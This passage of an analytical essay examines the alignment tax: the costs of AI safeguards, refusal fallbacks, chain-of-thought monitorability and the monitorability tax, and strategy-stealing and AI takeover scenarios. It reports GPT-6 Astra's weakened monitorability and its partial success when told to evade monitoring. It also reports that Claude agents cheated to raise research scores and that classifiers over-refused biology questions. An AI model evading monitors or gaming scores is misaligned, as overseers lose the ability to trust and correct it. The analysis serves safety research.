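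As with the earlier classifiers, some users lose much more than others. Zvi complained in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Fable passed a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions to Opus 4.8. A biologist who pays for Fable may therefore get Opus 4.8 for much of the working day. Anthropic says on its support site that it is working on safeguards with fewer false positives.

Test scores also leave out the conditions of using the product. According to Zvi, customers must let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days to use Fable. That could rule it out for an organization that has promised to delete its clients' records sooner. Users need to know which model they are getting, and Tech Jacks Solutions reports that Anthropic at first switched models silently, then apologized and made the switch visible from June 11.

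Anthropic uses fallback for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 as well. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that Claude reruns a blocked request on a less capable model and tells the user. Requests that try to extract the model's internal reasoning get no substitute answer, so *s* in the formula is zero for them.

### Restrictions on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI restricts the public version of its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, so that it refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the restriction exists because Astra, with suitable tools and access, can find unknown security flaws in well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

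A high score on a cybersecurity test may therefore be a poor guide to what the public can use. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, claims a score of 100 percent on a test called ExploitBench. To measure how much the restrictions reduce capability, someone would have to give the same test to the public version and an unrestricted one. Part of the difference in scores would be intended, because the restrictions are meant to stop attackers. The loss is the share of blocked work that would have helped defenders, such as a company checking its own servers.

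Astra's restrictions also vary between users. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that Astra was trained to refuse a wider range of requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk. A security researcher flagged by mistake would lose more help than an average refusal rate suggests. For users in general, OpenAI reports that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, while refusing fewer harmless ones. This compares two different models, so it doesn't show how much help either one withholds because of its safeguards.

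OpenAI also runs a monitor that looks for misaligned behavior whenever outside customers use Astra with tools. OpenAI calls the computation this requires "significant" but gives no figure. Customers might not notice the monitor, because Astra is faster than the model it replaced. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports simulations of one computer-use test in which Astra scored 72.6 percent at about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7 percent at about 75 minutes. With an improvement of that size, customers could easily miss a monitor that added a tenth to the time each task takes.

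### The monitorability tax

Monitoring is much easier when a model writes out its reasoning, because another model can check this *chain of thought* for signs of cheating or deception. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about an agent's behavior.

OpenAI built 13 evaluations, with 24 test environments, to measure how well a monitor can judge a model's behavior. Some evaluations change something in the task, such as adding a hint, and test whether the monitor can tell that the change affected the answer. Others test whether the monitor can tell which method the model used to solve a problem with only a few possible solutions, or whether the model cheated on a programming task where cheating can be checked independently.

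The score, called g-mean², combines two rates:

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

A monitor that catches 80 percent of the cases it should flag and correctly clears 90 percent of the rest scores 0.72, the product of the two rates. A monitor that flags everything scores 0 because it clears nothing.

OpenAI tested how model size affects monitorability by training a family of models whose pretraining computation varied by a factor of 100, then giving each one reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and programming tasks. It ran every model at several levels of reasoning effort and compared the monitorability of equally capable models, measuring capability by average score on three test suites. A small model that reasoned at length could match a large one that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor. A larger model does more computation per token, so it can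 do more of its thinking without writing it down.

The small model, however, needed more computation to reach the same capability. OpenAI calls this extra computation a *monitorability tax*. As an invented example, suppose the large model has 100 billion parameters and writes 1,000 tokens, while the small one has 10 billion and writes 15,000. Computation grows roughly with the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so the small model uses 1.5 times as much and the tax is 50 percent. OpenAI's description of the actual experiment doesn't include a single figure for the tax. The tax is a compute equivalent like Leike's, with monitorability as the benefit.

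OpenAI also describes the tax as a loss of capability. With a fixed amount of computation, a developer could let the large model reason for longer and get slightly better answers than the small model would give. A developer who chooses the small model accepts slightly worse answers in return for reasoning that is much easier to monitor.

OpenAI did not account for the added delay. In the example above, the small model writes 15 times as many tokens, so even if it produced each token five times as fast, the user would wait three times as long. OpenAI also trained each model only once, and one model's monitorability score was clearly out of line with the others. The capability tests covered the same subjects as the training, so the tax could be different for unfamiliar work.

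Developers can sometimes get more information without making the model reason at length every time. After the model had answered, OpenAI asked it a follow-up question, such as whether it had done anything "sketchy", and gave the monitor the model's reasoning in response. This generally improved monitorability, especially when the model had first reasoned only briefly, though OpenAI calls these results preliminary. A developer would use the extra computation only when an answer needed a closer look.

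### Astra's shorter reasoning

In that December 2025 work, OpenAI found that reinforcement learning had not noticeably reduced monitorability in two large training runs. Nine months later, it reported a substantial decrease in monitorability for Astra. According to OpenAI's system card, monitors given Astra's chain of thought did worse than those given GPT-5.6 Sol's at most reasoning lengths. Monitors given only actions did better with Astra, but those given both reasoning and actions, as OpenAI's production monitor is, generally did worse.

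The main cause was that Astra's written reasoning was shorter and more often empty or nearly empty, apparently because it had less need to write things down. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, measured how well Astra could solve mathematics problems without written reasoning. Its time horizon was 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. Unlike most measurements in the card, this one comes from outside the company.

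OpenAI could recover some of the lost monitorability by using more computation for longer chains of thought. In three of its test environments, the gap between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol largely closed when both models wrote longer chains of thought. But in two others, Astra remained harder to monitor at the same length. In one of these, changing a health question shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave seemingly independent grounds for them. More reasoning of that kind would give the monitor more text to read without revealing what had influenced the answer.

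Astra is also better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI told the models to reason under constraints, such as avoiding certain words or using only lowercase letters. Among chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Astra complied in 60.9 percent of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1 percent. Astra sometimes succeeded when told to evade monitoring, though OpenAI found no evidence that it could hide complicated reasoning inside unrelated text. These tests mostly measure what Astra can do on request, and OpenAI's other evaluations suggest that it breaks safety rules less often than its predecessor.

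If monitorability keeps falling, preserving it may require giving up some products as well as using more computation. OpenAI says it has no current plans to let customers run Astra without written reasoning, which would leave the monitor with only actions to examine. It also says it will not accept further losses of monitorability beyond a limit, which it has not specified, unless it finds new ways to show that a model's good behavior carries over to new situations.

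Some safety researchers worry that a change in model design will make the tax much larger. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) says that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly so that they can do more computation before writing each word. OpenAI is fairly sure that the architecture did not cause Astra's greater control over its reasoning. The researchers Fortune interviewed were more concerned that other companies would copy the technique and extend it until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. A developer who wanted readable reasoning would then have to give up the more efficient design.

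Kokotajlo, who now runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability. OpenAI has published some of its evaluation data and code so that other developers can report the same measurements, but some tests rely on private or restricted data.

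## Is a capability cost unavoidable?

Safety training has destroyed one capability in some models and left others almost unchanged, so we can't tell from the measurements whether some capability loss is unavoidable. In *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, Young (2026) looks for an answer in the geometry of a model's internal representations. Young wants to predict the loss before training starts, whereas Leike's earlier formula measures it afterward.

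### Safety and capability as directions

At each layer, a language model represents the text it is processing as a list of *d* numbers, which we can treat as a point in *d*-dimensional space. Young assumes that safety and each capability correspond to directions in this space. Moving the point along the safety direction makes the model safer, and moving it at right angles leaves safety unchanged. The best evidence for this assumption is that refusals seem to depend mostly on a single direction.

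Let *v* and *c* be unit vectors in the directions of safety and one capability, with an angle α between them. Safety training shifts the representation by a vector δ. The safety gain ΔS is how far δ moves the representation along *v*, and the capability change ΔC is how far δ moves it along *c*. The length of δ can't exceed a budget *B*, because developers usually penalize a model for drifting too far from the original.

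Suppose a developer wants a particular capability change ΔC and as much safety as possible. The shift must cover a distance of ΔC along *c*, which by Pythagoras leaves at most √(B² − ΔC²) for movement at right angles to *c*. The movement along *c* adds ΔC cos α to safety. The rest adds the most when it points toward *v* as far as it can, and then contributes sin α times its length. The largest possible safety gain is therefore

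ΔS = ΔC cos α + sin α √(B² − ΔC²)

The table shows this frontier for two angles, with *B* = 1.

| Capability change | Largest safety gain at 60 degrees | Largest safety gain at 120 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.866 | 0.866 |
| +0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| +1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Whether the angle between the safety and capability directions is 60 or 120 degrees, a developer can gain 0.866 units of safety without changing capability. To gain the maximum of 1, the developer has to move straight along the safety direction, which raises capability by 0.5 at 60 degrees and lowers it by 0.5 at 120 degrees.

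### What the squared rate hides

Young defines the *alignment tax rate* τ as the squared length of the part of *v* that lies within the space of capability directions. With one capability, τ = cos² α, and the safety available without changing capability is B√(1 − τ). The cosine is 0.5 at 60 degrees and −0.5 at 120 degrees, so the tax rate is 0.25 at both. Because squaring removes the sign, the tax rate doesn't distinguish safety training that improves a capability from safety training that damages it. A developer could avoid this problem by reporting the cosine itself.

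The lost sign also leads Young to misread the case where the angle is zero. The formula there reduces to ΔS = ΔC, so safety and capability rise together, but Young describes a "linear and unavoidable" trade-off in which any safety gain comes at nearly one-to-one capability cost. The unavoidable loss occurs at 180 degrees, where ΔS = −ΔC, although the tax rate is 1 at both angles.

The confusion may come from Young's description of *v* as a measure of "safety-relevant content". Young's example is a dangerous capability that points in the same direction as *v*, so that removing the danger means removing the capability. That would be correct if *v* pointed toward danger, but then moving along *v* would make the model less safe, and ΔS could not be a safety gain. Young's result on negative taxes also depends on which way *v* points. At 60 degrees, raising the capability by 0.1 increases the available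 safety gain from 0.866 to 0.912, whereas at 120 degrees the same increase reduces it to 0.812.

Even at 60 degrees, safety has a capability cost compared with a rival who ignores it. That rival could use the whole budget on capability and raise it by 1, while the developer who maximized safety raised it by only 0.5. The safe model's tax is therefore −0.5 relative to the original model and +0.5 relative to the rival's. In general, maximizing safety leaves a developer 1 − cos α behind the rival, which is zero only when the two directions coincide.

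The frontier is still useful as a standard for judging training methods such as uniform averaging, as Young suggests. Suppose that at 120 degrees, a developer moves straight along the safety direction and then averages the new weights equally with the old ones. If the representation moves half as far, the model gains 0.5 in safety and loses 0.25 in capability. For the same loss of capability, the frontier allows a safety gain of 0.96.

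Converting these distances into test scores also requires measuring how steeply each score changes along its capability direction, because Young scales every direction to length 1, which discards that information. If one score changes by 20 points per unit and another by 2, a shift of −0.5 lowers the first by 10 points and the second by 1, although both tests may have the same tax rate.

Holding a capability fixed can't make it easier to improve two safety goals together, such as harmlessness and helpfulness, because every shift that keeps the capability fixed was already available without the constraint. Young concludes that it can, but Young's formula measures each gain as a fraction of the most that goal could achieve alone, and the constraint can lower that maximum. For example, suppose two goals are at right angles to each other, and a capability is at 60 degrees to one and 120 degrees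 to the other. Without the constraint, both goals can gain 0.707. With it, the formula gives both a gain of 0.816, but the most either goal could achieve alone has fallen from 1 to 0.866, so the actual gain is 0.816 × 0.866, which is still 0.707.

### The part that shrinks with size

Models usually represent more features than they have dimensions, so unrelated features have to overlap a little. Young therefore splits the tax rate into two parts:

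τ = τ₀ + R(d)

The *irreducible tax* τ₀ comes from real connections between safety and a capability, and doesn't change with model size. The *packing residual* R(d) comes from the model's limited number of dimensions. Two random directions in *d* dimensions have an average squared cosine of 1/*d*, so *m* unrelated capabilities add about *m*/*d* to the tax rate. With 40 such capabilities, that is 0.01 in a model with 4,000 dimensions and 0.0025 in one with 16,000. But the residual doesn't shrink if the number of capabilities grows in proportion to the number of dimensions.

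Young gives persuasive writing as one example of a possible irreducible tax. Persuading and manipulating people both require modeling a reader's beliefs and anticipating objections, so a model of any size that loses one skill may also lose the other. Chemistry may be similar, since the same knowledge helps with homework and with making dangerous compounds.

Young proposes testing this by measuring each task's tax at several sizes within a family of models. If the tax keeps falling as models grow, the overlap is incidental and larger models will solve the problem. If it levels off, Young concludes that there is a fundamental trade-off. But the tax rate is squared, which removes the sign that shows whether safety training helps or harms a task. A task that levels off at 0.25 could be one that safety training will always improve, so the test also needs the sign from before squaring.

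Nobody seems to have run this test, but *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) comes close. Canale studies how much effort it takes to make models of different sizes equally safe, and represents that effort as *aNᵅ*, where *N* is model size and α is an exponent unrelated to Young's angle. If α is below 1, the effort grows more slowly than model size, as Christiano wanted.

For classifiers built from the open Pythia models, the computation needed to push the success rate of attacks below 10 percent grew as model size to the power 0.60, so a model ten times larger would need about four times as much. In a pilot study of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the exponent was −0.05 for correcting false answers and 0.48 for correcting risky statements about how the model would behave. The estimate for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) was 0.89, but this result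 was inconclusive.

These results are encouraging, but they measure training effort rather than lost capability. Canale lists lost capability at a fixed level of safety as another way to measure the burden, and found no earlier paper that had measured the burden directly by any method. One earlier finding in Canale's survey does look like a capability loss that levels off. When Askell and colleagues used a prompt to make models behave like assistants, the drop in performance on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, did not depend on model size. But a model prompted to act as an assistant might do worse on this test for reasons unrelated to safety.

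Results from small models may also be too optimistic. In the Qwen2.5 pilot, the exponents for false answers and risky statements rose toward 1 among the largest models. Canale proves that the exponent must rise whenever the total effort is a sum of power laws with different exponents, because the fastest-growing one eventually dominates. Suppose one problem takes 10*N*^0.5 units of effort and another takes 0.1*N*^1.2. The total grows with an exponent of about 0.51 at *N* = 1, 0.89 at *N* = 1,000 and 1.2 at *N* = 1,000,000, so safety eventually takes a growing share of resources.

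### Linear, local and average-case

Young acknowledges that the theory assumes models encode safety linearly. If the encoding is more complicated, the angle between two directions won't capture the trade-off. A single refusal direction is also a weak basis for a theory of safety. Ulurmak and Kurban point out that finding components linked to refusal doesn't show that safety as a whole is a filter attached to the model.

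The theory also applies only to small changes. A large change may rotate the safety and capability directions, so a shift that began at 60 degrees to a capability might end at 100, going from helping the capability to hurting it. Sun and colleagues recalculate their protected directions during training for this reason. If the penalty for drifting restricts some directions more than others, the angles also have to be measured after rescaling the space, which can turn an apparent gain into a loss.

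Young's shift is an average over many inputs, so the theory can predict a test score but not how the model responds to an attacker searching for the worst input. Young expects the tax for resisting attacks to be higher. The lack of a worst-case prediction matters a great deal for Christiano's method, which tests whether a system does anything terrible on *any* input.

Finally, the theory takes the safety direction as given. If researchers choose a direction that tracks polite refusals, a model could move along it without losing capability and still deceive its users. Young considers choosing the right direction the harder problem.

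### Byrnes's dials

In October 2021, Steven Byrnes argued that some trade-offs between safety and capability are inevitable in artificial general intelligence. He compared them to a dial with "more safe but less capable" at one end and "less safe but more capable" at the other. His examples are about how people test and use a system:

- Testing a system before release makes it safer, but takes staff, money and computation away from building the next one.
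- An AI works faster if it can carry out plans that people don't understand.
- Internet access, money and extra computers make an AI more capable, and make a failure harder to contain.
- An AI that follows laws and customs very cautiously will miss some actions that would have been good and effective.

Byrnes grants that some testing also helps capability, because developers learn how their system works. But any testing beyond the amount that is best for capability means giving up capability for safety.

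A list of examples doesn't prove that every safe design faces one of these trade-offs. A developer could avoid the testing trade-off only if more testing had no safety value. That could happen if everyone were already certain that the system was safe, which is very unlikely for a new and powerful AI. It could also happen if no test could detect the remaining danger, for example because the system was clever enough to behave well whenever it was being tested. The cautious choice would then be not to release the system, and the developer would lose all of its capability instead of some. I find this argument convincing for testing, and a similar one works for human approval.

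Byrnes objected to researchers dismissing an alignment proposal as soon as they found a dial in it that trades capability for safety. He would reject a proposal outright only if two conditions both held. The first is that an unsafe AI could carry out plans that the safe one never could, even with more time, money and computation. A rule against particle accelerator designs that nobody understands creates this kind of gap. The second is that the safe AI would be too weak to do superhuman research on AI safety, which might find a way around the limit.

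A dial also doesn't show that a safe system must be less capable than the model it started from, because other training may add more ability than the safety measure removes. The losses Byrnes describes are mostly of time and access, which Young's geometry leaves out, so the same model could have a negative performance tax and still take longer to release.

### The case for a negative tax

*The case for a negative alignment tax*, a post from September 2024, argues that researchers should look for safety techniques that also make AI more capable, because even developers who cared only about competing would then have to adopt them. The post accepts that some trade-offs between safety and capability would remain, but claims that a good technique could improve the whole range of options.

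The post's main example is that GPT-4 is both more useful and more aligned than the pretrained model it came from. It also reports a survey of more than a hundred alignment researchers, about 65 percent of whom disagreed that advancing capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive goals. This is weak support, because a single project that served both goals would show that they aren't mutually exclusive.

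Several commenters objected to the GPT-4 example. GPT-4's developer trained it to answer questions and to refuse dangerous ones. Learning to answer made the model much more useful and arguably more dangerous, while learning to refuse made it safer and slightly less useful. One commenter doubted that capability would suffer if raters rewarded only helpfulness. The right comparison for testing this is a helpful-only model. That model has also learned to answer questions, so GPT-4 gains no advantage over it from that training.

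The objection is strong if "safety" means harmlessness. But Christiano defines an aligned AI as one that tries to do what its operator wants, and training a model to follow instructions may be part of that. Someone who uses this definition can fairly call GPT-4's improvement a benefit of alignment, but can't use it as evidence that refusals or protection against takeover don't reduce capability.

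The commenter who raised that doubt also made a more general objection, using the example of agents that think through the consequences of an action before taking it. Thinking ahead can improve both safety and performance, but a developer could have the agent check only whether the action will work. Adding an ethical check takes slightly longer, so the tax is small but positive. The same reasoning applies to any technique if a rival can copy the part that improves performance and leave out the part that improves safety.

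A technique avoids this objection only if nobody can separate the two parts. A rival who copied it would then get the safety as well, and the most capable system anyone could build would be safe. The tax relative to that system is zero, which is enough to remove the incentive to build something unsafe. A technique can therefore have a negative tax relative to a particular counterpart, but not relative to the best system that a developer with no safety requirements could build at the same expense.

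Judd Rosenblatt, chief executive of AE Studio, suggested a candidate for an inseparable technique. A commenter had argued that an agent pursuing one goal will achieve less of it if it must also serve somebody else's. Rosenblatt replied that developers could build an agent whose own goals include the welfare of others, and that important social skills might depend on having such goals. But a skilled con artist understands what other people want without caring whether they get it. If understanding is enough for social skill, a rival could build an equally skilled agent that doesn't care about others' welfare.

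### From fine-tuning to future systems

Young's theory describes small changes to an existing model, so it concerns today's fine-tuning, as does the GPT-4 example. For this kind of training, Ulurmak and Kurban conclude that researchers should measure safety and usefulness together instead of assuming an unavoidable loss. Byrnes's argument and Rosenblatt's proposal concern future systems and rest on reasoning about how those systems would work.

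Good results from fine-tuning may not carry over to transformative AI. A commenter on the 2024 post pointed out that alignment research could make AI products more useful while dangerous transformative AI remained easier to build than a safe version. The reply accepted this point.

The cost may also change as AI becomes more capable. *Safety tax functions*, a post from October 2024, treats the safety tax as a function of a technology's capability instead of a single number. If researchers solve alignment for good, the function falls to zero at some level of capability and stays there. If every advance brings new dangers, developers may have to keep spending a share of their resources on safety forever. The tax might be almost zero for a model whose answers people can easily check, but large for a later model trained the same way, because people can no longer tell which of its plans are safe.

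## How close to the reference must a safe system come?

A safe system that performs 5 percent worse than an unaligned one might be useless or adequate, depending on what people need it for. A small disadvantage can grow into a large one if the system has to compete with unaligned AI for decades. But a system that only has to do a particular job, such as alignment research, can fall far short of the reference and still be good enough.

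### The strategy-stealing assumption

Christiano's case for near parity depends on an assumption he set out in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). He supposes that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources could use a comparable strategy to gain about as much influence. He means flexible influence, such as money or computing power, which people can acquire before they know what they want to do with it.

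Suppose unaligned AIs control 1 percent of the world's resources, and people with aligned AIs control the other 99 percent. We can divide the people into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the unaligned AIs. If every group can do as well as the unaligned AIs, people will end up with about 99 percent of the influence. The same reasoning applies to any other starting share.

The name "strategy-stealing" comes from game theory. In symmetrical games where an extra move can never hurt a player, the second player can't have a guaranteed way to win, because the first player could make any move and then follow the same strategy. Christiano imagines an aligned AI that works for people and finds a good strategy by whatever procedure the unaligned AI would have used, not by spying on its rival and copying what it does.

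The game theory supports this only by analogy. The original proof is about a game in which two players take turns and one of them wins, while the real world has many players who act at the same time and can all lose. One critic pointed out that the theorems closest to Christiano's case either cover a very specific kind of game or assume that a group already knows the other players' strategies.

Christiano had made a similar estimate in a podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*. He guessed that if 10 percent of powerful AIs were aligned, people would get roughly 10 percent of the value they would get if all were aligned. He saw little difference between a guaranteed tenth of the world's resources and a one-in-ten chance of getting everything. On this view, falling behind reduces how much of the future people control, but they don't necessarily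 lose everything.

### How copying can fail

Christiano lists eleven ways the strategy-stealing assumption could fail. He considers alignment the most important, because people can't match an unaligned AI's strategy if their own AI is less capable or isn't really working for them. An alignment tax makes the assumption partly false. For example, an AI that waits for human approval can't use a strategy that depends on acting within seconds.

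Other failures could happen even if alignment had no capability cost:

- **Fragility.** People need food, air and a livable climate. An unaligned AI could start a pandemic without endangering itself, and people may have no equally damaging threat to make in return.
- **Recklessness.** An AI willing to risk destroying everything can use strategies that careful people would reject. Christiano didn't consider this a big problem, because he thought extinction was much easier to cause on purpose than by accident. He later agreed that anyone who actually wants a lifeless universe would also have an advantage.
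- **Short-term preferences.** People want to spend much of what they have on their own lives, while an unaligned AI might invest everything in the distant future.
- **Poor coordination.** People disagree with each other and follow laws and customs that an unaligned AI might ignore.

Christiano thinks that short-term preferences would put people at a disadvantage only once. Suppose people control half of all resources but devote only half of their share to the long term. They would then invest 25% of all resources against the AI's 50%, which gives them a third of the total invested instead of half. After that, they could invest as effectively as the AI does. A commenter replied that even a one-time loss could mean losing much of the universe's potential value. In the same discussion, Christiano said the list of failures should probably also include people handing their resources to an unaligned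 AI because it seems like a good idea at the time.

The commenter also doubted that an AI could respect its user's decisions and still keep up with an unaligned planner. Christiano thought it could, because a user who expected the rivals' resources to be more useful would want the AI to do what the rivals were doing. The commenter replied that a user might know this and still be unable to act on it. In a chess game against a superhuman program, you might know that your opponent is getting better positions, but your only remedy would be to let your own program choose every move. Christiano's argument works for money, but it is less clear how it would apply to something like a reputation or an alliance, whose value the user might not recognize until too late.

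Christiano still concluded that the assumption was mostly true, but at least two readers thought his list showed the opposite. If they are right, matching the reference may not be enough. Because people are fragile and badly coordinated, they might need an aligned AI that is better than its unaligned rivals, or far more resources at the start.

### How a small handicap grows

Suppose the safe side and the unaligned side start with equal resources. The unaligned side grows by 20 percent a year, multiplying its resources by 1.20. The safe side's multiplier is 5 percent smaller, or 1.14, so it grows by 14 percent. After *t* years, the safe side's share of the total is

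0.95ᵗ / (0.95ᵗ + 1)

After 20 years, 0.95ᵗ is about 0.36, so the safe side's share is 0.36/1.36, or about 26 percent. The table shows its share for other handicaps and periods.

| Reduction in yearly multiplier | After 10 years | After 20 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 47 percent | 45 percent | 38 percent |
| 5 percent | 37 percent | 26 percent | 7 percent |
| 10 percent | 26 percent | 11 percent | 0.5 percent |

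A large initial advantage gives people much more time. If they started with a 99 percent share and had the 5 percent handicap, they would still have about 97 percent after 20 years. Their share would take about 90 years to fall to half.

A 5 percent performance tax might not reduce growth by this much. If the safe side earned 5 percent less profit each year and reinvested all of it, its growth rate would fall from 20 to 19 percent, and it would still have about 46 percent of the total after 20 years. If it lost 5 percent of its resources once and then grew as fast as its rival, it would keep about 49 percent forever. How close a safe system must come to the reference therefore depends on whether the tax slows growth, and for how long. Christiano mentions a possible interim period of about 1,000 years in which people would try not to lose influence. Over 1,000 years, even a handicap of 0.1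 percent a year would reduce a 50 percent share to 27 percent.

Conflict could make a small gap matter sooner. Christiano told 80,000 Hours that he expected powerful rivals to avoid war by dividing influence according to who would probably win one. Suppose a side that is 5 percent weaker would lose a war 80 percent of the time. It might then have to accept about 20 percent of the influence immediately, without any compounding. (The odds are invented, but even small differences in strength can decide some contests.)

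### When delay matters more than ability

Kokotajlo described three futures in which safe systems would need different strengths. He didn't claim that these were the likeliest futures.

In the first, which he calls "FOOM", an AI at one laboratory becomes capable enough to start improving extremely fast and getting much cheaper. The group that controls it gains a decisive advantage. The outcome depends mostly on who gets there first, so a project that takes 100 days longer loses even if its system is twice as capable and half the price.

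In "Gradual Economic Takeover", growth speeds up over several decades until billions of AI agents do most of the world's work, and nobody holds most of the power. The most successful designs shape the future, so cost and performance decide the outcome, and being a few months late hardly matters.

"Final Conflict" has the same kind of economy, but several powerful groups spend almost a decade struggling for control through propaganda, alliances and other means short of open war. A smaller group with better strategy can defeat a richer one, so each group needs the most capable AI advisers it can get and can afford to pay a lot for them.

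The same safety method could be a good choice in one future and a bad one in another. Kokotajlo guessed that training an AI to have human values would take a long time to get right but add little expense and sacrifice little performance. That would suit a gradual takeover, which leaves time to finish the work. He thought methods based on amplification would be ready sooner but would be more expensive and produce less capable systems. In a FOOM, the lower performance wouldn't matter as long as the system was capable enough to start improving rapidly. The expense would be a minor problem because the first project to get that far could probably attract enormous investment, perhaps by being nationalized.

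His last example was an AI trained to avoid having large effects on the world. This might work well in an ordinary economy, where most jobs don't require large effects. But an adviser to a world leader is useless if it can't have a large effect.

Safe systems most need to nearly match the reference in cost and performance in the gradual scenario, because small differences have decades to compound. Kokotajlo was particularly worried that at least one unaligned AI would cut ethical corners that aligned AIs wouldn't. He thought the resulting advantage might be small and, if so, would matter only under extremely intense competition. He hoped for moderate time pressure, with enough time to align AI but not enough for every small advantage to decide the outcome.

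### Capable enough to help

A safe system can't be arbitrarily weak. Hubinger considers a proposal to do nothing as unacceptable as an unsafe one. Doing nothing can't directly cause a catastrophe, but it doesn't stop anyone else from causing one. He wants a safe system to reduce the wider risk, and suggests it could do so by showing others how to build safe AI, helping with later alignment research, or giving its developers a decisive advantage they could use to reduce that risk.

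How close a safe system must come depends on its purpose. A demonstration has to work well enough that other developers want to copy it, so it may have to come close to the reference. An AI that helps with research has to produce useful results. An AI meant to give its developers a decisive advantage may have to be far better than everyone else's at one task, but it can be bad at everything else.

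Some researchers aim for an AI that can safely take one "pivotal act", an action that greatly improves people's chances of solving alignment. Supporters of this idea told Christiano that such an AI wouldn't have to be radically smarter than a person or do things people can't understand, so they saw little reason to work on methods for controlling much stronger systems.

This lower standard assumes that one action can be enough and that a developer will have time to choose it. Christiano thought the developer probably wouldn't be able to choose. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he said it was plausible that only about two years would pass between AI having a very large economic effect and AI being able to do everything. Even on that short timeline, he expected the first human-level AI to arrive in a world full of systems almost as good. In that world, its developers couldn't pick one convenient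 task, because people would be using AI for all kinds of work, and each use would have to be safe.

He gave roughly a one-in-four chance that the developer of such an AI could gain a decisive advantage, and said other people might put it at two in three. Neither estimate is extreme enough to justify planning for only one of these worlds. A gradual change would also help safety, because developers could learn from non-catastrophic failures.

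Carlsmith's *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* also sets a lower standard than parity. Its definition of a solution doesn't require "fully competitive safety", meaning that careful developers can keep up with extremely incautious ones, or methods that will work for every later, more powerful AI. Carlsmith thinks people should consider giving up some benefits of AI for safety and looking for ways to get others without building superintelligent agents. A developer who meets this standard has a safe system, but somebody still has to prevent incautious developers from causing a catastrophe.

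### A 1,000 percent tax on alignment research

Leike argues in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that a performance tax too high for a commercial product could be acceptable for AI systems doing alignment research. In a competitive market, he thinks even a 10 percent tax could be prohibitive, because customers can easily switch to a cheaper model. But alignment researchers have good reason to share their results, and an AI that helps them doesn't need to compete for customers.

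He considers a case in which every new generation of AI needs a fixed amount of alignment work. Suppose developing the new system costs $100 million, and an untaxed AI could do the alignment work for $1 million. A tax of 1,000 percent adds $10 million, so the work costs $11 million, or 11 percent of the development cost. In general, if the untaxed work costs a fraction *a* of development and the tax is *T* percent, the taxed work costs

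*a* × (1 + *T*/100)

The result depends heavily on *a*. If the untaxed alignment work cost 20 percent as much as development, the same tax would raise that to 220 percent.

Leike warns that this calculation works only if the tax doesn't rise much from one generation to the next. Each generation of aligned AI helps align its successor, so a higher tax on one generation makes the next round of alignment research more expensive. Suppose the untaxed research always costs 1 percent as much as development, but an aligned AI needs 11 times the computation of an unaligned one in the first generation, and that multiple doubles with each generation. Alignment research would then add 11 percent to the cost of developing the first system, 22 percent to the second, 44 percent to the third and 88 percent to the fourth, nearly doubling its cost.

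The tax matters less if researchers need to find only one solution that keeps working as AI becomes more powerful, because they then need to fund the search only once. If an untaxed AI could find the solution for $1 billion, a 1,000 percent tax would raise the cost to $11 billion. Governments and companies could afford that if they could raise $50 billion in time, but they could not afford a 10,000 percent tax, which would raise the cost to $101 billion. Leike thinks a tax of either size could be acceptable, depending on the numbers.

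Delay is harder to tolerate. If alignment research falls behind progress in capabilities, developers would have to slow down or pause, which Leike thinks would be very hard to coordinate. Extra computation doesn't have to cause a delay if it can run in parallel. A research AI that needs 11 attempts at each problem can make them all at once on 11 times as many computers. But if it has to reason 11 times as long, a three-month project takes almost three years, and by then the system the project was meant to align may already be in use.

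The argument also assumes that people can trust the research. A weak but honest assistant is useful even at a high price, but one that makes persuasive mistakes could be worse than none, however much computation its developers buy. The Claude agents that worked on weak-to-strong training in 2026 sometimes cheated to raise their scores, so researchers had to check their results.

### Holding everyone to the same standard

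A safe system doesn't need to match an unaligned one if nobody is allowed to use the unaligned one. Suppose a safety rule makes every company's AI 20 percent more expensive to run. Customers would pay more, but no company would lose business to a less careful rival. Christiano described this to 80,000 Hours as an agreement that everyone will meet a certain bar on safety. It could be an informal agreement between developers, a national law or a treaty.

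This depends on people being able to tell whether others are keeping the agreement, which Christiano considered very difficult. A company can't easily prove that it is following the rules without revealing research that its competitor could use. Even showing the competitor all the code running on its computers might not be enough, because the visible project could be a cover for the real research going on somewhere else.

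Christiano saw two ways around this. Companies could keep their research separate and let in monitors whom their rivals trust, though the monitors would have to see enough to detect cheating without giving away the companies' secrets. Or the companies could share everything and develop AI together. The leader would then lose its advantage, so they would have to agree on compensation unless the leader was willing to give up its advantage to reduce the danger. Christiano thought sharing would be easy if each rival believed it was behind, and might also be acceptable to rivals who knew they were about equally advanced. If the United States and China each believed they were ahead, both would expect to lose by sharing.

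A lower alignment tax would make any agreement easier to enforce. Suppose inspectors catch one violation in ten. If breaking the rules gains a company $10 million, the fine has to exceed $100 million for cheating to lose money on average. If it gains $1 billion, the fine has to exceed $10 billion, which might be more than the company could pay. An agreement can make parity unnecessary, but a large capability gap between safe and unsafe systems would still give people a strong reason to break it.

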